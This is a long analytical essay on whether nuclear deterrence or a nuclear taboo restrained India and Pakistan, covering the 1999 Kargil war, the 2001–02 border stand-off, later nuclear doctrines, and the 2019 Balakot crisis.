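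Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, supports Riedel's account. In the part of his memoir reprinted in Outlook India's *Excerpts*, an angry Clinton tells Sharif that it was crazy enough to let his military cross the line and start a border war, and now to "prepare nuclear forces for action". In the prologue to a reprint of his essay, *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2009), Riedel calls Talbott's version "entirely consistent" with his own.

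The agreement between Riedel and Talbott is weaker evidence than it appears. Dawn describes Riedel as the only other person at the talks between Clinton and Sharif, so Talbott presumably learned what they said from Riedel or from Clinton. Riedel also writes of the reports that "we received", so both men relied on the same intelligence. Their accounts are good evidence that senior American officials believed Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons, but they count as only one source on whether it was.

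Pakistani leaders deny that they readied nuclear weapons, and Musharraf said he had not moved any nuclear assets. They were in a position to know, but they had strong reasons to deny it even if it was true. Musharraf later ruled Pakistan and needed foreign governments to trust him with its arsenal. Admitting that he had readied nuclear weapons, perhaps without telling his prime minister, in a war he had started would have damaged that trust.

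Some Pakistani leaders have gone further and said that Pakistan had no deliverable nuclear weapon in 1999. This claim deserves a little more weight because it would be an embarrassing one for a government to invent. If it is true, Pakistan started a war with a stronger neighbour about a year after its nuclear tests, without being able to carry out a nuclear threat. Neither fear nor norms would then be needed to explain why Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. But the claim could equally be a convenient way to rebut Riedel, and Sharif did not make it to Clinton when it would have been most useful.

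Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* finds no public evidence that Pakistan began readying its weapons in any crisis, but its case studies start with the 2001–02 stand-off, after Kargil. Tannenwald, in her Stimson Center essay, thinks Pakistan probably moved some warheads toward the border in 1999. That seems a fair guess, given how seriously the Americans took the reports, but nobody has shown publicly that Pakistan intended to use the warheads.

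### Why India stayed behind the line

A Pakistani threat cannot have made India hold back in the first place, because Vajpayee's government had already set its limit by 24 May. Sharif's first hint came on 27 May, when he told Pakistanis that for the first time they could meet an armed attack "on equal terms". On 30 May Ahmad said that Pakistan would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. The CIA's report came five weeks later. These signals may have helped to keep the limit in place.

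But deterrence can work without a threat. Vajpayee knew in May that Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier, and that may have been enough to deter him. Pravin Sawhney and V. K. Sood write in a 2003 book that Tannenwald quotes that Vajpayee was known to have seriously considered the danger of a Pakistani nuclear strike if India widened the war. This is the most direct evidence about the man who gave the order, but it is hearsay, and the quoted line does not identify the people who knew what he was thinking.

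India's earlier wars with Pakistan also point to deterrence. Sumit Ganguly compares Kargil with the 1965 war, when Indian troops reached the outskirts of Lahore. The political scientist Vipin Narang cites both that war and the 1971 war, when India invaded East Pakistan, to argue that India had fewer inhibitions before the two countries had nuclear weapons. The three wars differed in other ways, though. In 1965 Pakistan followed its infiltration with an open offensive by its regular army, whereas in 1999 it denied that its army was involved. In 1971 the main fighting was over East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh, and India was not responding to a raid in Kashmir. The comparison makes it likely that something new restrained India in 1999, and nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, but it does not rule out others.

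Gerchicoff treats Kargil as a crucial test of the idea that nuclear weapons make states cautious. The idea would fail, he says, if one side kept pushing for a military victory after the other had signalled nuclear escalation, and he thinks it passes. But India kept attacking for weeks after Ahmad's remark and had won most of the ground by July, so his argument holds only in a narrower form. Fear of nuclear war may have limited where India fought, but it did not make India settle for less than the full withdrawal it wanted.

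India also had ordinary military reasons to keep the war small. Malik, who commanded the Indian army, lists Pakistan's assumptions about it before the war: years of fighting insurgents had tired it, its weapons were obsolete, and it was short of junior officers. He concedes that these were true "only to an extent". The Wire's *Kargil @ 25* adds that the army stripped artillery from its strike corps, the formations that would lead an invasion of Pakistan, to retake the heights at Kargil. An attack elsewhere would have been risky even if Pakistan had had no nuclear weapons.

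The diplomatic reasons were at least as strong. In Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton*, India's deputy ambassador in Washington at the time recalls that American officials and politicians warned him everywhere he went that India must not cross the LoC. They thought even India's bombing on its own side was excessive. India had angered them with its nuclear tests a year earlier, and its restraint won them over. Pakistan was losing its friends while Indian troops recovered the heights. If Vajpayee had crossed the LoC, he would have risked American support to make gains he turned out not to need.

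These calculations are partly connected to deterrence. The Americans were so nervous partly because both countries had just tested nuclear weapons. *Explaining Indian Moderation During Crises, 1999–2016* ranks nuclear deterrence above American crisis management and the lack of good military options in explaining India's restraint, arguing that the other two depend on it. This is persuasive about the Americans, who would have paid less attention to a mountain war between states without nuclear weapons. It is less persuasive about India's military options, since Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not cause India's shortage of officers.

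### What Malik's letter shows

The strongest evidence for a norm is a confidential letter that Malik sent to his army commanders during the war. According to his vice-chief, he wrote, "Nuclear weapons are political weapons and will not be used in war-fighting." Tannenwald takes this as some evidence of rule-following, and it helps her case that the letter was private, because Malik was not trying to impress foreign governments. The rule also predated the war. In August 1998 Malik told the novelist Amitav Ghosh that India believed in no first use and that political leaders would have complete control of the weapons.

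The letter is limited evidence of the taboo. Malik gives his commanders a rule without a moral reason, and a general who simply thought that nuclear weapons were useful for deterrence and useless in battle could have written the same sentence. His commanders also had no nuclear weapons to fire, so the letter did not stop them from using any. However, *Pakistan, India mulled nuclear option in Kargil* (*The Express Tribune*, 2015) sets Riedel's claims beside an account by the Indian journalist Barkha Dutt that India too was ready to risk nuclear use. The article is a press summary of a recollection, and Malik's letter is better evidence of what the army was told.

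The larger difficulty is that the letter concerns Malik's rejection of Indian nuclear use, not Vajpayee's decision to keep infantry and aircraft from crossing the LoC. The taboo does not forbid such a crossing. An Indian general could believe that using nuclear weapons first would be monstrous and still favour a conventional attack on Lahore, like the one in 1965. The letter therefore supports the view that India would not have used nuclear weapons first, but India had almost no reason to do so in a war it was winning.

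Indian officials said that they stayed behind the LoC mainly out of concern for world opinion and to "keep the moral high ground". But that opinion was about territory. The joint statement of 4 July refers repeatedly to the LoC and does not mention nuclear weapons, though Clinton may have left them out because he was handling the subject privately.

A nuclear norm could have kept India's conventional forces from crossing the Line of Control in one way. India wanted other countries to accept it as a responsible nuclear power, and it may have thought that such a power should avoid even a conventional war that could turn nuclear. In *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, a RAND study of the lessons of Kargil, Tellis, Fair and Medby expected this self-image to be "an important brake" on India's responses to later provocations. Such a norm would be broader than the taboo, because it would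 cover the risks a state takes as well as the weapons it uses. It would also depend on India's wish for acceptance. Malik later wrote that the order not to cross the line drew severe public criticism and might not be acceptable next time. He treated it as a policy that the next government could change.

### Carranza's case for the taboo

In *Deterrence or Taboo?* (2018), Mario Carranza argues that the taboo, not deterrence, explains why neither side used nuclear weapons in 1999 or in the 2002 stand-off. Indian leaders privately threatened to widen the war if Pakistan did not withdraw, so in his view Pakistan's nuclear weapons had not deterred them. He argues that the taboo influenced both governments because they expected nuclear use to damage their reputations, but he does not claim that either had come to believe it was wrong. He hopes that the established nuclear powers can help turn this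 concern for reputation into real acceptance of the taboo.

Tannenwald, who did more than anyone to establish the idea of the taboo, replies that the evidence is "mixed" and does not justify dismissing deterrence so easily. As evidence for deterrence, she points to Vajpayee's reported fear of a nuclear strike, India's greater freedom in 1965 and 1971, and above all its willingness to take heavy losses at Kargil when it could have opened a second front. She also accepts Malik's letter and the concern for world opinion as signs of a norm. She concludes that Indian leaders may not have fully internalised the taboo, and that worry about reputation probably restrained them more than conviction did.

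Tannenwald's argument is more convincing, because leaders who threaten to escalate may still fear doing so. Mishra gave his warning to Berger, who could put pressure on Pakistan, and a government that dreaded a wider war would have had good reason to seek American help before starting one. Some Indian leaders also said later that Pakistan's weapons deterred them from a large-scale war but would not have stopped them from crossing the LoC if they had needed to. On that account, India could have been sincere about a limited attack while still being deterred from a larger one. But Tannenwald also notes that India was about ten days from escalating, which suggests that neither fear nor any norm would have restrained it indefinitely.

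Carranza also treats the two countries' decisions as one. Even if Pakistan's arsenal did not deter India from widening the war, India's arsenal may still have deterred Pakistan, the side that might have wanted to use nuclear weapons, from using them. Much of Tannenwald's reply has the same gap. Vajpayee's fear and India's losses are evidence about why India kept the war small, but not about why Pakistan kept it conventional.

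### Why Pakistan did not use its weapons

Pakistan was losing only mountaintops on India's side of the LoC, which by its official account it had never occupied. Indian troops did not enter Pakistani territory or threaten Pakistan's survival. Berger feared that if India expanded the war, Pakistan would probably lose it and turn to its nuclear arsenal. Because Vajpayee held back and Sharif withdrew, Pakistan's leaders never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

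A nuclear strike in July 1999 would have made little sense for Pakistan even without a norm against it. Pakistan would have been using nuclear weapons to rescue soldiers whose presence it denied, on ground that was not vital to it, against an enemy that could retaliate with its own. It would have lost its remaining foreign support while it was asking Washington for help. It may not even have been able to deliver the weapons. Any one of these reasons could have been enough, so Pakistan's non-use of nuclear weapons at Kargil is very weak evidence that a norm restrained it.

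Pakistani officials' statements are slightly more informative. Malik recalls that Pakistan's minister for religious affairs and others spoke of possible nuclear use during the war, and that foreign governments condemned them for it. Within two days of Ahmad's remark about using any weapon, a Pakistani spokesman explained that Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons. Officials evidently knew that an open nuclear threat would draw foreign criticism. This fits Carranza's view that the norm works through reputation, but it also fits a government that had conveyed its threat and now wanted to deny it. Sood thinks the remarks were always meant for a domestic audience.

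At Blair House, Clinton compared the crisis with the Cuban missile crisis and began to say what would follow if even one bomb were used. In Talbott's account, Sharif finished the sentence by saying "it would be a catastrophe." Sharif was talking about consequences, and he could say this without sharing the taboo. He also did not clearly control the weapons, since that power lay with the army. Musharraf denied moving any of them, but his denial does not show whether he would have thought it wrong to use one.

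## The 2001–02 stand-off and the doctrines that followed it

Pakistan's next crisis with India began in December 2001, two years into Pervez Musharraf's rule. It ended without a war, but Musharraf later said that he had considered using nuclear weapons during it, and explained why he held back. India found its mobilisation slow and costly, while Pakistan's leaders came away more confident in their deterrent. Over the following years, both countries changed what they said about first use and what they built.

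### Ten months on the border

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament in Delhi. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan, demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 named men, and sent nearly 800,000 troops towards the border. Pakistan mobilised too and finished sooner because its bases were closer. According to Rediff, a study by Polly Nayak and Michael Krepon put the combined force at about one million soldiers, who faced each other from late December until October 2002. India recalled its ambassador and the military hotline went unused, so the two governments communicated mostly through speeches or Washington.

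India reportedly planned a commando raid across the Line of Control (LoC) for January but called it off. On 12 January Musharraf condemned the attack on parliament and banned five militant organisations, and the next day Pakistan detained more than 800 people. By then India had lost the chance of surprise because its reserve formations had taken over a month to reach the border. Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later recalled that Indian leaders were fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border (quoted in Sood). They thought use itself "uncertain, perhaps doubtful", but they expected an all-out war. His account supports the view that deterrence restrained India, though he feared a large conventional war at least as clearly as a nuclear one.

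The second peak came on 14 May, when three attackers killed soldiers and their families at an army camp at Kaluchak, in Jammu. Sood gives the toll as 34, while the Nautilus Institute study, by Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb, gives 31. Pakistani intelligence thought an Indian attack was almost inevitable. In late May Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, the Ghauri, Ghaznavi and Abdali, within four days. It notified India beforehand, and an Indian spokesperson dismissed the tests as "missile antics" aimed at a Pakistani audience. Western governments began moving embassy families out.

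In early June the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, obtained a pledge from Musharraf to do his utmost to stop infiltration across the LoC permanently. By late June infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 percent, according to Sood. India withdrew its troops in October. It had spent about $1.5 billion and suffered 798 casualties without going to war, and the mobilisation had not permanently ended militant attacks. But Mishra told Stolar, in *To The Brink*, that the peace process of the following years could begin only after the two countries had gone to the edge of war.

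### Kidwai's four thresholds

Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military office that manages Pakistan's arsenal for the National Command Authority (NCA), the country's top decision-making body for nuclear weapons. He told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake. According to Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, he then listed four situations in which it would use them if deterrence failed:

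- India attacks and conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
- India strangles Pakistan economically, for example with a naval blockade or by stopping the waters of the Indus.
- India destabilises Pakistan politically or creates large-scale subversion inside it.

The physicists say their quotations convey the precise meaning of what people told them, but not always the exact words, so there is little point in analysing how much land "a large part" might be. Kidwai gave no figures, and the vagueness helped him because India would have to stay well short of any line he might have in mind.

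Sood and the Nautilus Institute study treat the interview as a signal that Pakistan sent during the stand-off. According to their report of 14 January 2002, the Italian physicists had proposed the visit because of the turmoil in Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kidwai may have used the occasion to warn India, but Pakistan did not arrange the visit for that purpose.

Yusuf and Zeb think he meant to reassure Western governments, which worried that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early in a war. His visitors were not reassured and asked whether the conditions were too broad and vague. He answered that there was no risk of nuclear war as long as both sides made rational decisions. The visitors concluded that Pakistan seemed to think of its arsenal as a local doomsday machine.

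Much of this list is compatible with T. V. Paul's version of the norm, which can give way when a state's survival is in doubt. The list conflicts with the nuclear taboo, because every condition on it allows first use. The last two conditions could be met without an Indian invasion. Within months, an Indian minister suggested scrapping the treaty that guarantees Pakistan most of its water. Pakistan replied by citing its threshold for economic strangulation, and so used its nuclear threat to deter something other than a military attack.

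### Powell's call and Musharraf's sleepless nights

In late May 2002 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, telephoned Musharraf. In the account Tannenwald quotes in her Stimson Center essay, Powell said, "You know and I know that you can't possibly use nuclear weapons". He added that nobody had used one since 1945 and told Musharraf to "stop scaring everyone". Musharraf apparently replied, "I know that."

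Powell was using the tradition of non-use as an argument, and Musharraf did not dispute it. But Musharraf gave up nothing by agreeing, and he badly needed American help. The quotation comes from the study by Nayak and Krepon, who interviewed Powell, so it may well be Powell's own memory of how he handled the call. The quotation is good evidence that an American leader took the tradition seriously and expected a Pakistani general to recognise it. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Indian tanks had been approaching Lahore.

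Musharraf said in a 2017 interview that he had thought about a nuclear strike on India during the 2002 crisis, and that the prospect of Indian retaliation had dissuaded him. He recalled lying awake on many nights, wondering whether he could bring himself to deploy the weapons. His claim that deterrence held him back deserves some weight, because he could have made himself look humane by citing a moral objection. But it also suited him to suggest that Pakistan's threats had been real. His sleeplessness may have come from a moral scruple or only from imagining what India would do in return. India did not attack, so he never had to decide under the conditions Kidwai had described.

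The interview also makes it harder to trust what Pakistani leaders said in public at the time. On 2 June 2002, days after Powell's call, Musharraf said that "any sane individual cannot even think" of nuclear war, but he later said that he had thought about it that year. Abdul Sattar, his foreign minister, had said in December that any use of nuclear weapons "should be inconceivable for any state", but Pakistan never gave up the option of using them first. Both men evidently knew what foreign governments wanted to hear, as one would expect if the norm works through reputation, but their statements are poor evidence of what they believed.

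### Threats meant for Washington

In April 2002 Musharraf told a German magazine that nuclear weapons would be a last resort if Pakistan was about to be "wiped off the map". Tannenwald thinks this was probably a catalytic threat, meant mainly to make a third power step in. In the catalytic strategy, an idea from the political scientist Vipin Narang, a regional state with a small arsenal threatens nuclear use so that a superpower, usually the United States, will intervene on its behalf and calm the conflict. Even if India thinks the threat is a bluff, the strategy can work if the United States is alarmed enough to restrain India.

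Tannenwald points out that this strategy depends on a norm, which analysts of the strategy rarely mention. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not threaten the United States directly, but she argues that American leaders would still have reason to rush to prevent it. Nuclear use anywhere would end the tradition, violate the taboo and possibly make nuclear weapons seem normal, besides causing a humanitarian disaster and perhaps damaging the climate. Pakistani leaders know that Americans care about this, and they exploit that concern when they make a public threat.

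Her argument is persuasive, but outsiders can fear millions of deaths without believing in any special rule about nuclear weapons. In 2002 the United States also had a more immediate reason to intervene. It was fighting in Afghanistan and depended on Pakistan for air bases, a supply route and troops on the Afghan border, and Pakistani leaders kept reminding it that a war with India would draw those troops away. Washington would therefore have tried hard to stop even a conventional war. The norm probably made the American response more urgent, but the crisis does not show that Pakistan's threats would have failed without the norm.

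If Tannenwald is right, the taboo gives Pakistan a reason to make nuclear threats. A government can exploit the taboo without sharing it, as long as it knows that other governments share it. But if Pakistan carried out a threat, the outsiders whose help it wanted would turn against it, so the taboo could also make nuclear use less attractive.

Yusuf and Zeb argue that much of India's posturing in 2002 was also meant to win American support, and they describe the diplomacy as a competition for Washington's favour. They call most of Pakistan's statements and missile tests "noise", meant to put others on notice, and find no evidence of preparations for nuclear use. Musharraf's interview is consistent with that finding, since a leader can consider a nuclear strike without ordering preparations for one. In the next crisis, however, India or the United States could mistake such noise for preparation.

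*Waning Nuclear Taboo in South Asia*, a reply to Tannenwald in South Asian Voices by the retired CIA officer Harry Hannah, warns that catalytic threats may be losing their effect. Foreign governments are frustrated by Pakistan's support for militants and increasingly value India as a partner, so they may be less willing to rescue Pakistan from a crisis. Hannah adds that their past interventions may have encouraged the risky behaviour they were trying to contain.

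The Mumbai attacks of November 2008 produced a crisis without nuclear threats. Ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 174 people, including 26 foreigners, over three days. Pakistan expected an Indian attack and planned to answer it with conventional strikes on Indian military sites, but India did not mobilise and told Washington that it was not planning military action. Narang thinks Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first helped discourage an Indian strike, even though nobody mentioned it. Some people in Delhi at the time told Sood the same, while others said India lacked the means to hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders. Pakistan had little to gain from threats once India held back, and Yusuf and Zeb suggest that it also feared threats would push the United States to India's side. Washington intervened anyway, as it had in 2002,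 so it evidently did not need a Pakistani threat to do so. The Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis* judged the dispute unresolved and expected further attacks.

### India's pledge and Pakistan's refusal

Vajpayee announced India's no-first-use (NFU) pledge to parliament on 27 May 1998, along with a promise never to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. In 2003, the year after the stand-off, India reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in reply to a chemical or biological attack, as the United States already did. The revised pledge therefore permits first use in those cases, which the taboo forbids.

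The pledge is still the closest thing in South Asia to a written version of the taboo. According to Tannenwald, Indian leaders used it to present their country as a responsible nuclear power, which helped them obtain a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2008. They also cite it when they resist treaties that would limit their arsenal, and it makes Pakistan look irresponsible by comparison. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in 2019 that the pledge came from India's "own ethos" and not from world pressure, but his defence minister said the same year that its future would depend on circumstances.

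After the 2008 Mumbai attacks, some Indian analysts argued that the no-first-use pledge had failed to deter terrorism. India's arsenal was never meant to do that, and the government kept the pledge. Keeping it is modest evidence of commitment, though India would have lost much of its reputation for restraint by dropping it.

Pakistan has never published an official nuclear doctrine, and only one of its leaders, President Asif Ali Zardari, has offered a pledge of no first use. In November 2008, days before the Mumbai attacks, he told an Indian newspaper that Pakistan would not be the first to use nuclear weapons and that he had always opposed "the very concept of nuclear weapons". The military made it clear that he had no authority to change the policy.

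Tannenwald concedes that Zardari had a reputation for telling Western audiences what they wanted to hear, but she argues that his remark was not empty talk, because it got him into trouble with his own army. That is a fair defence of his sincerity, although he may not have foreseen the trouble. The army's reaction matters more to whether the norm binds Pakistan, since the army controls the weapons. Kidwai made the army's view clear in May 2024, when he was retired and advising the NCA. Kristensen and colleagues report that he said Pakistan "does not have a No First Use policy" and repeated the sentence for emphasis.

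Tannenwald cites a study by Khan, Miro and Wueger, which concludes that Pakistani leaders value the norm and would probably not break it unless they saw a threat as existential. This conclusion is close to Paul's account of the tradition, but it leaves open how a government with a weaker army would define an existential threat while Indian forces were advancing.

### Cold Start and the Nasr missile

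India's slow mobilisation in 2001–02 led its strategists to look for a faster way to attack. Under an idea called Cold Start, India would keep integrated brigade-sized formations ready to make shallow strikes into Pakistan at short notice. Each strike would be too limited to threaten Pakistan's survival, so Pakistan would have no good reason to answer it with nuclear weapons. India would stay below Kidwai's thresholds for territory and military losses. Indian officials said they had not adopted Cold Start.

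Pakistan prepared for it anyway. Kidwai described the expected attack as eight or nine brigades (32,000 to 36,000 troops) crossing the border simultaneously within two to four days. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 kilometres, later 70. That is too short to reach strategic targets in India, and the missile appears to have no purpose except to hit invading troops. The US intelligence community has listed it as deployed since 2013. In 2002 Kidwai had told the Italian physicists that nuclear artillery was not then part of Pakistan's programme. By 2015 he was saying that tactical nuclear weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations".

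The Nasr addresses a credibility problem that NATO also faced in Cold War Europe. India might doubt that Pakistan would destroy Delhi over a strip of desert, but it could more easily believe that Pakistan would fire a small weapon at Indian troops on Pakistani soil. India's declared policy, however, is massive retaliation, and it does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons. India's threat may also be hard to believe, because it would mean destroying Pakistan in reply to one small explosion on Pakistani territory. Each government is relying on the other to find its threat credible enough not to test it.

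Pakistan calls the wider policy full-spectrum deterrence. In a 2023 speech Kidwai said it includes strategic, operational and tactical weapons, a range of explosive yields, and a free choice of targets, including cities, Indian weapons and troops on the battlefield. He said the weapons cover distances "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", enough to reach all of India. Sethi, an Indian analyst, sees the policy as cover for Pakistan's support of militants, while Pakistani officials say the weapons are purely defensive.

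Officials' statements reflect the change. In 2002 Kidwai set the threshold for nuclear use at the loss of a large part of Pakistan's territory. In 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said Pakistan would not hesitate to use its tactical weapons "if anyone steps on our soil". A remark in a television interview is weak evidence of a war plan, and a government that privately felt bound by the taboo would still have reason to talk this way. The missiles are stronger evidence, because Pakistan spent money on weapons whose only plausible use is on a battlefield. But building them does not prove that Pakistan would fire them first, since NATO relied on similar weapons throughout the Cold War and never used one.

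The Nasr may also undermine Pakistan's older strategy of bringing in the United States. Hannah points out that battlefield nuclear weapons make it harder for diplomats to intervene in time. In 2002 Armitage had weeks to act. If Pakistan had to decide within two to four days whether to fire at advancing brigades, an American envoy might not arrive in time.

### Warheads apart from missiles

India and Pakistan have long stored their nuclear warheads away from their missiles, which gives leaders time to reconsider and makes an accidental launch much less likely. Musharraf said that Pakistan's bombs were in a "disassembled state". Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of Pakistan's missile complex, said in 2013 that the country keeps the three or four parts of each warhead at separate locations and assembles them only just before a launch.

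The need to prevent unauthorised use may also explain why Pakistan stored its weapons in parts. In 2002 it had no electronic locks on them, and participants at one of the Italians' meetings argued that disassembly made locks unnecessary. Pakistan relied on a rule that three people must agree to any procedure involving the weapons. Kidwai also said that it could assemble the bombs "very quickly", so the delay may be short. Storage in parts is hard to reconcile with the Nasr, which Pakistan describes as a quick-response system and which would have to be ready before Indian troops overran it. No recent public evidence shows whether Pakistan would keep the Nasr's warheads separate in a crisis, and it has altered parts of its nuclear forces and command since 2025.

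More is known about India, where the practice is weakening. Kristensen and Korda's *Indian nuclear forces* noted in 2024 that India was putting missiles in sealed canisters and sending submarines on deterrence patrols, which suggested that it might be moving towards keeping some warheads on their launchers in peacetime. A submarine at sea cannot fetch warheads from a depot on land, so it must carry them to be able to retaliate. Kristensen and Korda add that India may occasionally have put some warheads on high alert. By 2026 SIPRI estimated that India had deployed about 12 warheads and kept 178 in storage, according to ThePrint. On that estimate, the old practice still covers about 94 percent of India's arsenal.

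Indian analysts dispute what this means. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, says that media reports often confuse a submarine's normal operation with a high state of alert. The distinction is reasonable because a submarine can carry a warhead without being ready to fire it within minutes. SIPRI's estimate is also a cautious inference from patrols, not a sighting of warheads. But even without a high state of alert, warheads that used to sit in a depot may now be at sea on missiles, and India would then no longer have the delay that separate storage provided.

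### Whether India is preparing to strike first

India might have a less defensive reason for improving its forces. If Pakistan fired a Nasr at Indian troops and India replied by destroying Pakistani cities, Pakistan could use its remaining weapons on Indian cities. India could prevent this only by destroying Pakistan's arsenal before Pakistan used it. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons a counterforce strike, and they call it a disarming strike if it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate.

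Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2018–19) that India is exploring this option. They cite Indian officials who have suggested exceptions to the NFU pledge that would allow India to strike first if a Pakistani attack seemed imminent. They also note that India is acquiring more accurate and responsive missiles, better surveillance, and missile defences that might stop any Pakistani missiles that survived a first strike. In their view, a state that only wanted to retaliate against cities would not need all these capabilities. They do not claim that India could carry out such a strike now, and they think it would be exceptionally difficult.

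Rajesh Rajagopalan replied in a 2020 paper, *India and Counterforce: A Question of Evidence*, that neither the officials' remarks nor the weapons show a change of strategy. The remarks are weak evidence, since India has not changed its official doctrine to match them. The weapons are ambiguous because each has another use. India needs long-range missiles and surveillance to deter China, and Sethi sees India's missile defences as protection for its retaliatory forces. Tannenwald considers the small size of India's arsenal the most important evidence against a first-strike plan, though she also thinks India is loosening its definition of NFU and raising its readiness.

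Some arithmetic shows why a disarming strike would be so hard. Suppose that Pakistan's 170 or so warheads were at 20 sites, that India knew every location, and that each attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying its target. India would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of destroying all 20 sites. If Pakistan dispersed its warheads to 60 sites in a crisis, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. The numbers of sites are invented, and India could improve its odds by attacking each site more than once, but it would also have to find missiles that move by road. Sethi concludes that no state in the region can disarm another.

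Rajagopalan is more convincing about what India can do today. Clary and Narang are more convincing about where its capabilities are heading, because accurate missiles and good surveillance would help in a first strike whatever India's reason for buying them. In a 2017 paper that Tannenwald discusses, Paul Kapur finds none of this alarming. He argues that India will respect the taboo about as much as the superpowers did in the Cold War, using nuclear weapons to coerce but not to fight. Tannenwald accepts the comparison but rejects his conclusion, because India had gone further than the superpowers by writing the taboo into its doctrine. If India abandons that position, the norm will have become weaker, even if India behaves no worse than the superpowers did.

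Pakistan could react to the possibility of an Indian disarming strike without being certain that India is planning one. Warheads stored in parts are useless until assembled, so an army that fears losing them has reason to assemble and disperse them at the first sign of a crisis. India might then detect the movement and interpret it as preparation for an attack.

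## The 2019 Balakot crisis

On 18 September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. India announced on 29 September that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control (LoC) overnight and attacked several militant launch pads, but Pakistan denied that any raid had happened and so had no need to retaliate. India had made such raids before without publicising them. Yusuf and Zeb suggest in the Nautilus Institute study that the publicity could make it hard for Indian leaders to do less after the next attack, because voters would expect at least as strong a response.

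### From the Pulwama bombing to the pilot's release

On 14 February 2019 a young Kashmiri drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police in Pulwama district. The *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019* (2019), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, put the dead at 40, and later accounts give as many as 46. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack, while Pakistan denied any part in it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who faced a general election that spring, promised a strong response. Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner in Islamabad, flew home to advise the government. In *Pulwama*, a chapter of his memoir, he recalls telling ministers that diplomacy offered them few options. The army chief told him that India's coming attack would be much bigger than its 2016 raids.

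Early on 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called the group's biggest training camp, near the town of Balakot. The site was about 50 kilometres beyond the LoC, in a Pakistani province outside disputed Kashmir. India had not sent aircraft so deep into Pakistan since the 1971 war. Its official statement called the raid a "non-military preemptive action", meaning that India had targeted militants rather than Pakistan's armed forces.

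Pakistani insiders disagree about how their leaders chose a reply. Dawn's *National Security Committee backed Bajwa in Balakot crisis* (2025) relies on two people who attended the decisive meeting. They say General Zubair Hayat, chairman of the joint chiefs, proposed full mobilisation and a declaration of war, which Prime Minister Imran Khan thought made no sense. The meeting instead approved a limited daylight air operation proposed by the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa. A retired defence secretary had claimed that Bajwa advised restraint and lost the argument.

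On 27 February Pakistani aircraft struck open ground near Indian military sites in Kashmir. Yusuf and Zeb say the planners meant to miss by 500 yards, so that India would see what Pakistan could have hit. Indian fighters took off to meet them. Pakistan shot down one, a MiG-21, and captured its pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman. Videos of him, bloodied and blindfolded, spread on social media within hours.

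That evening India threatened to fire missiles at Pakistan, according to a March 2019 Reuters reconstruction. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat spoke of six missiles, and the minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three for every one of India's. An Indian official denied knowing of any threat, but Bisaria later confirmed it. The News International's *Imran tried to talk to Modi after Balakot airstrikes* summarises his account, in which Pakistan's army warned that nine Indian missiles could come at any time. Khan tried to call Modi around midnight, but the Indian side refused the call. American officials, who were in Hanoi for a summit with North Korea, spent the night talking to both governments. On 28 February Khan told parliament that Pakistan would release the pilot, and Varthaman returned to India on 1 March.

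Modi later told voters there would have been a "night of murder" if Pakistan had kept the pilot. Pakistani officials call the release a voluntary gesture that gave India a way out. Pakistan had already shown that it could answer an air strike and had little to gain by keeping the pilot, so it may not have needed much persuading.

The two governments also disagree about what their aircraft hit. India said it had killed "a very large number" of militants, and Indian media reported 350 dead. Pakistan said the bombs fell on an empty hillside. An AFP reporter whom the Pakistani army escorted to the site saw a crater, two broken trees and three mud houses, one with a collapsed wall. The army chose what the reporter saw, but India never produced evidence of the deaths. International Crisis Group (2019) thought India's claim lacked credence because of that missing evidence. The participants who spoke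 to Dawn in 2025 conceded that India had aimed at a real building, a seminary that they said taught local children, but they too said the bombs had missed.

Only the loss of India's MiG-21 is undisputed. India says that Varthaman shot down a Pakistani F-16 before his MiG-21 was lost, but International Crisis Group dismissed that claim for lack of evidence. A Pakistani account says that India also lost a Su-30. Yusuf and Zeb consider this account credible, but it relies on Pakistan's word alone.

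### How strong the nuclear signals were

The most serious nuclear signal would have been a submarine carrying nuclear missiles at sea, because India stores most of its warheads separately. When India's first missile submarine, the *Arihant*, completed a patrol in November 2018, Pakistan's foreign minister called the patrol "the first actual deployment of ready-to-fire nuclear warheads in South Asia", according to the Arms Control Association's *Indian Submarine Completes First Patrol*.

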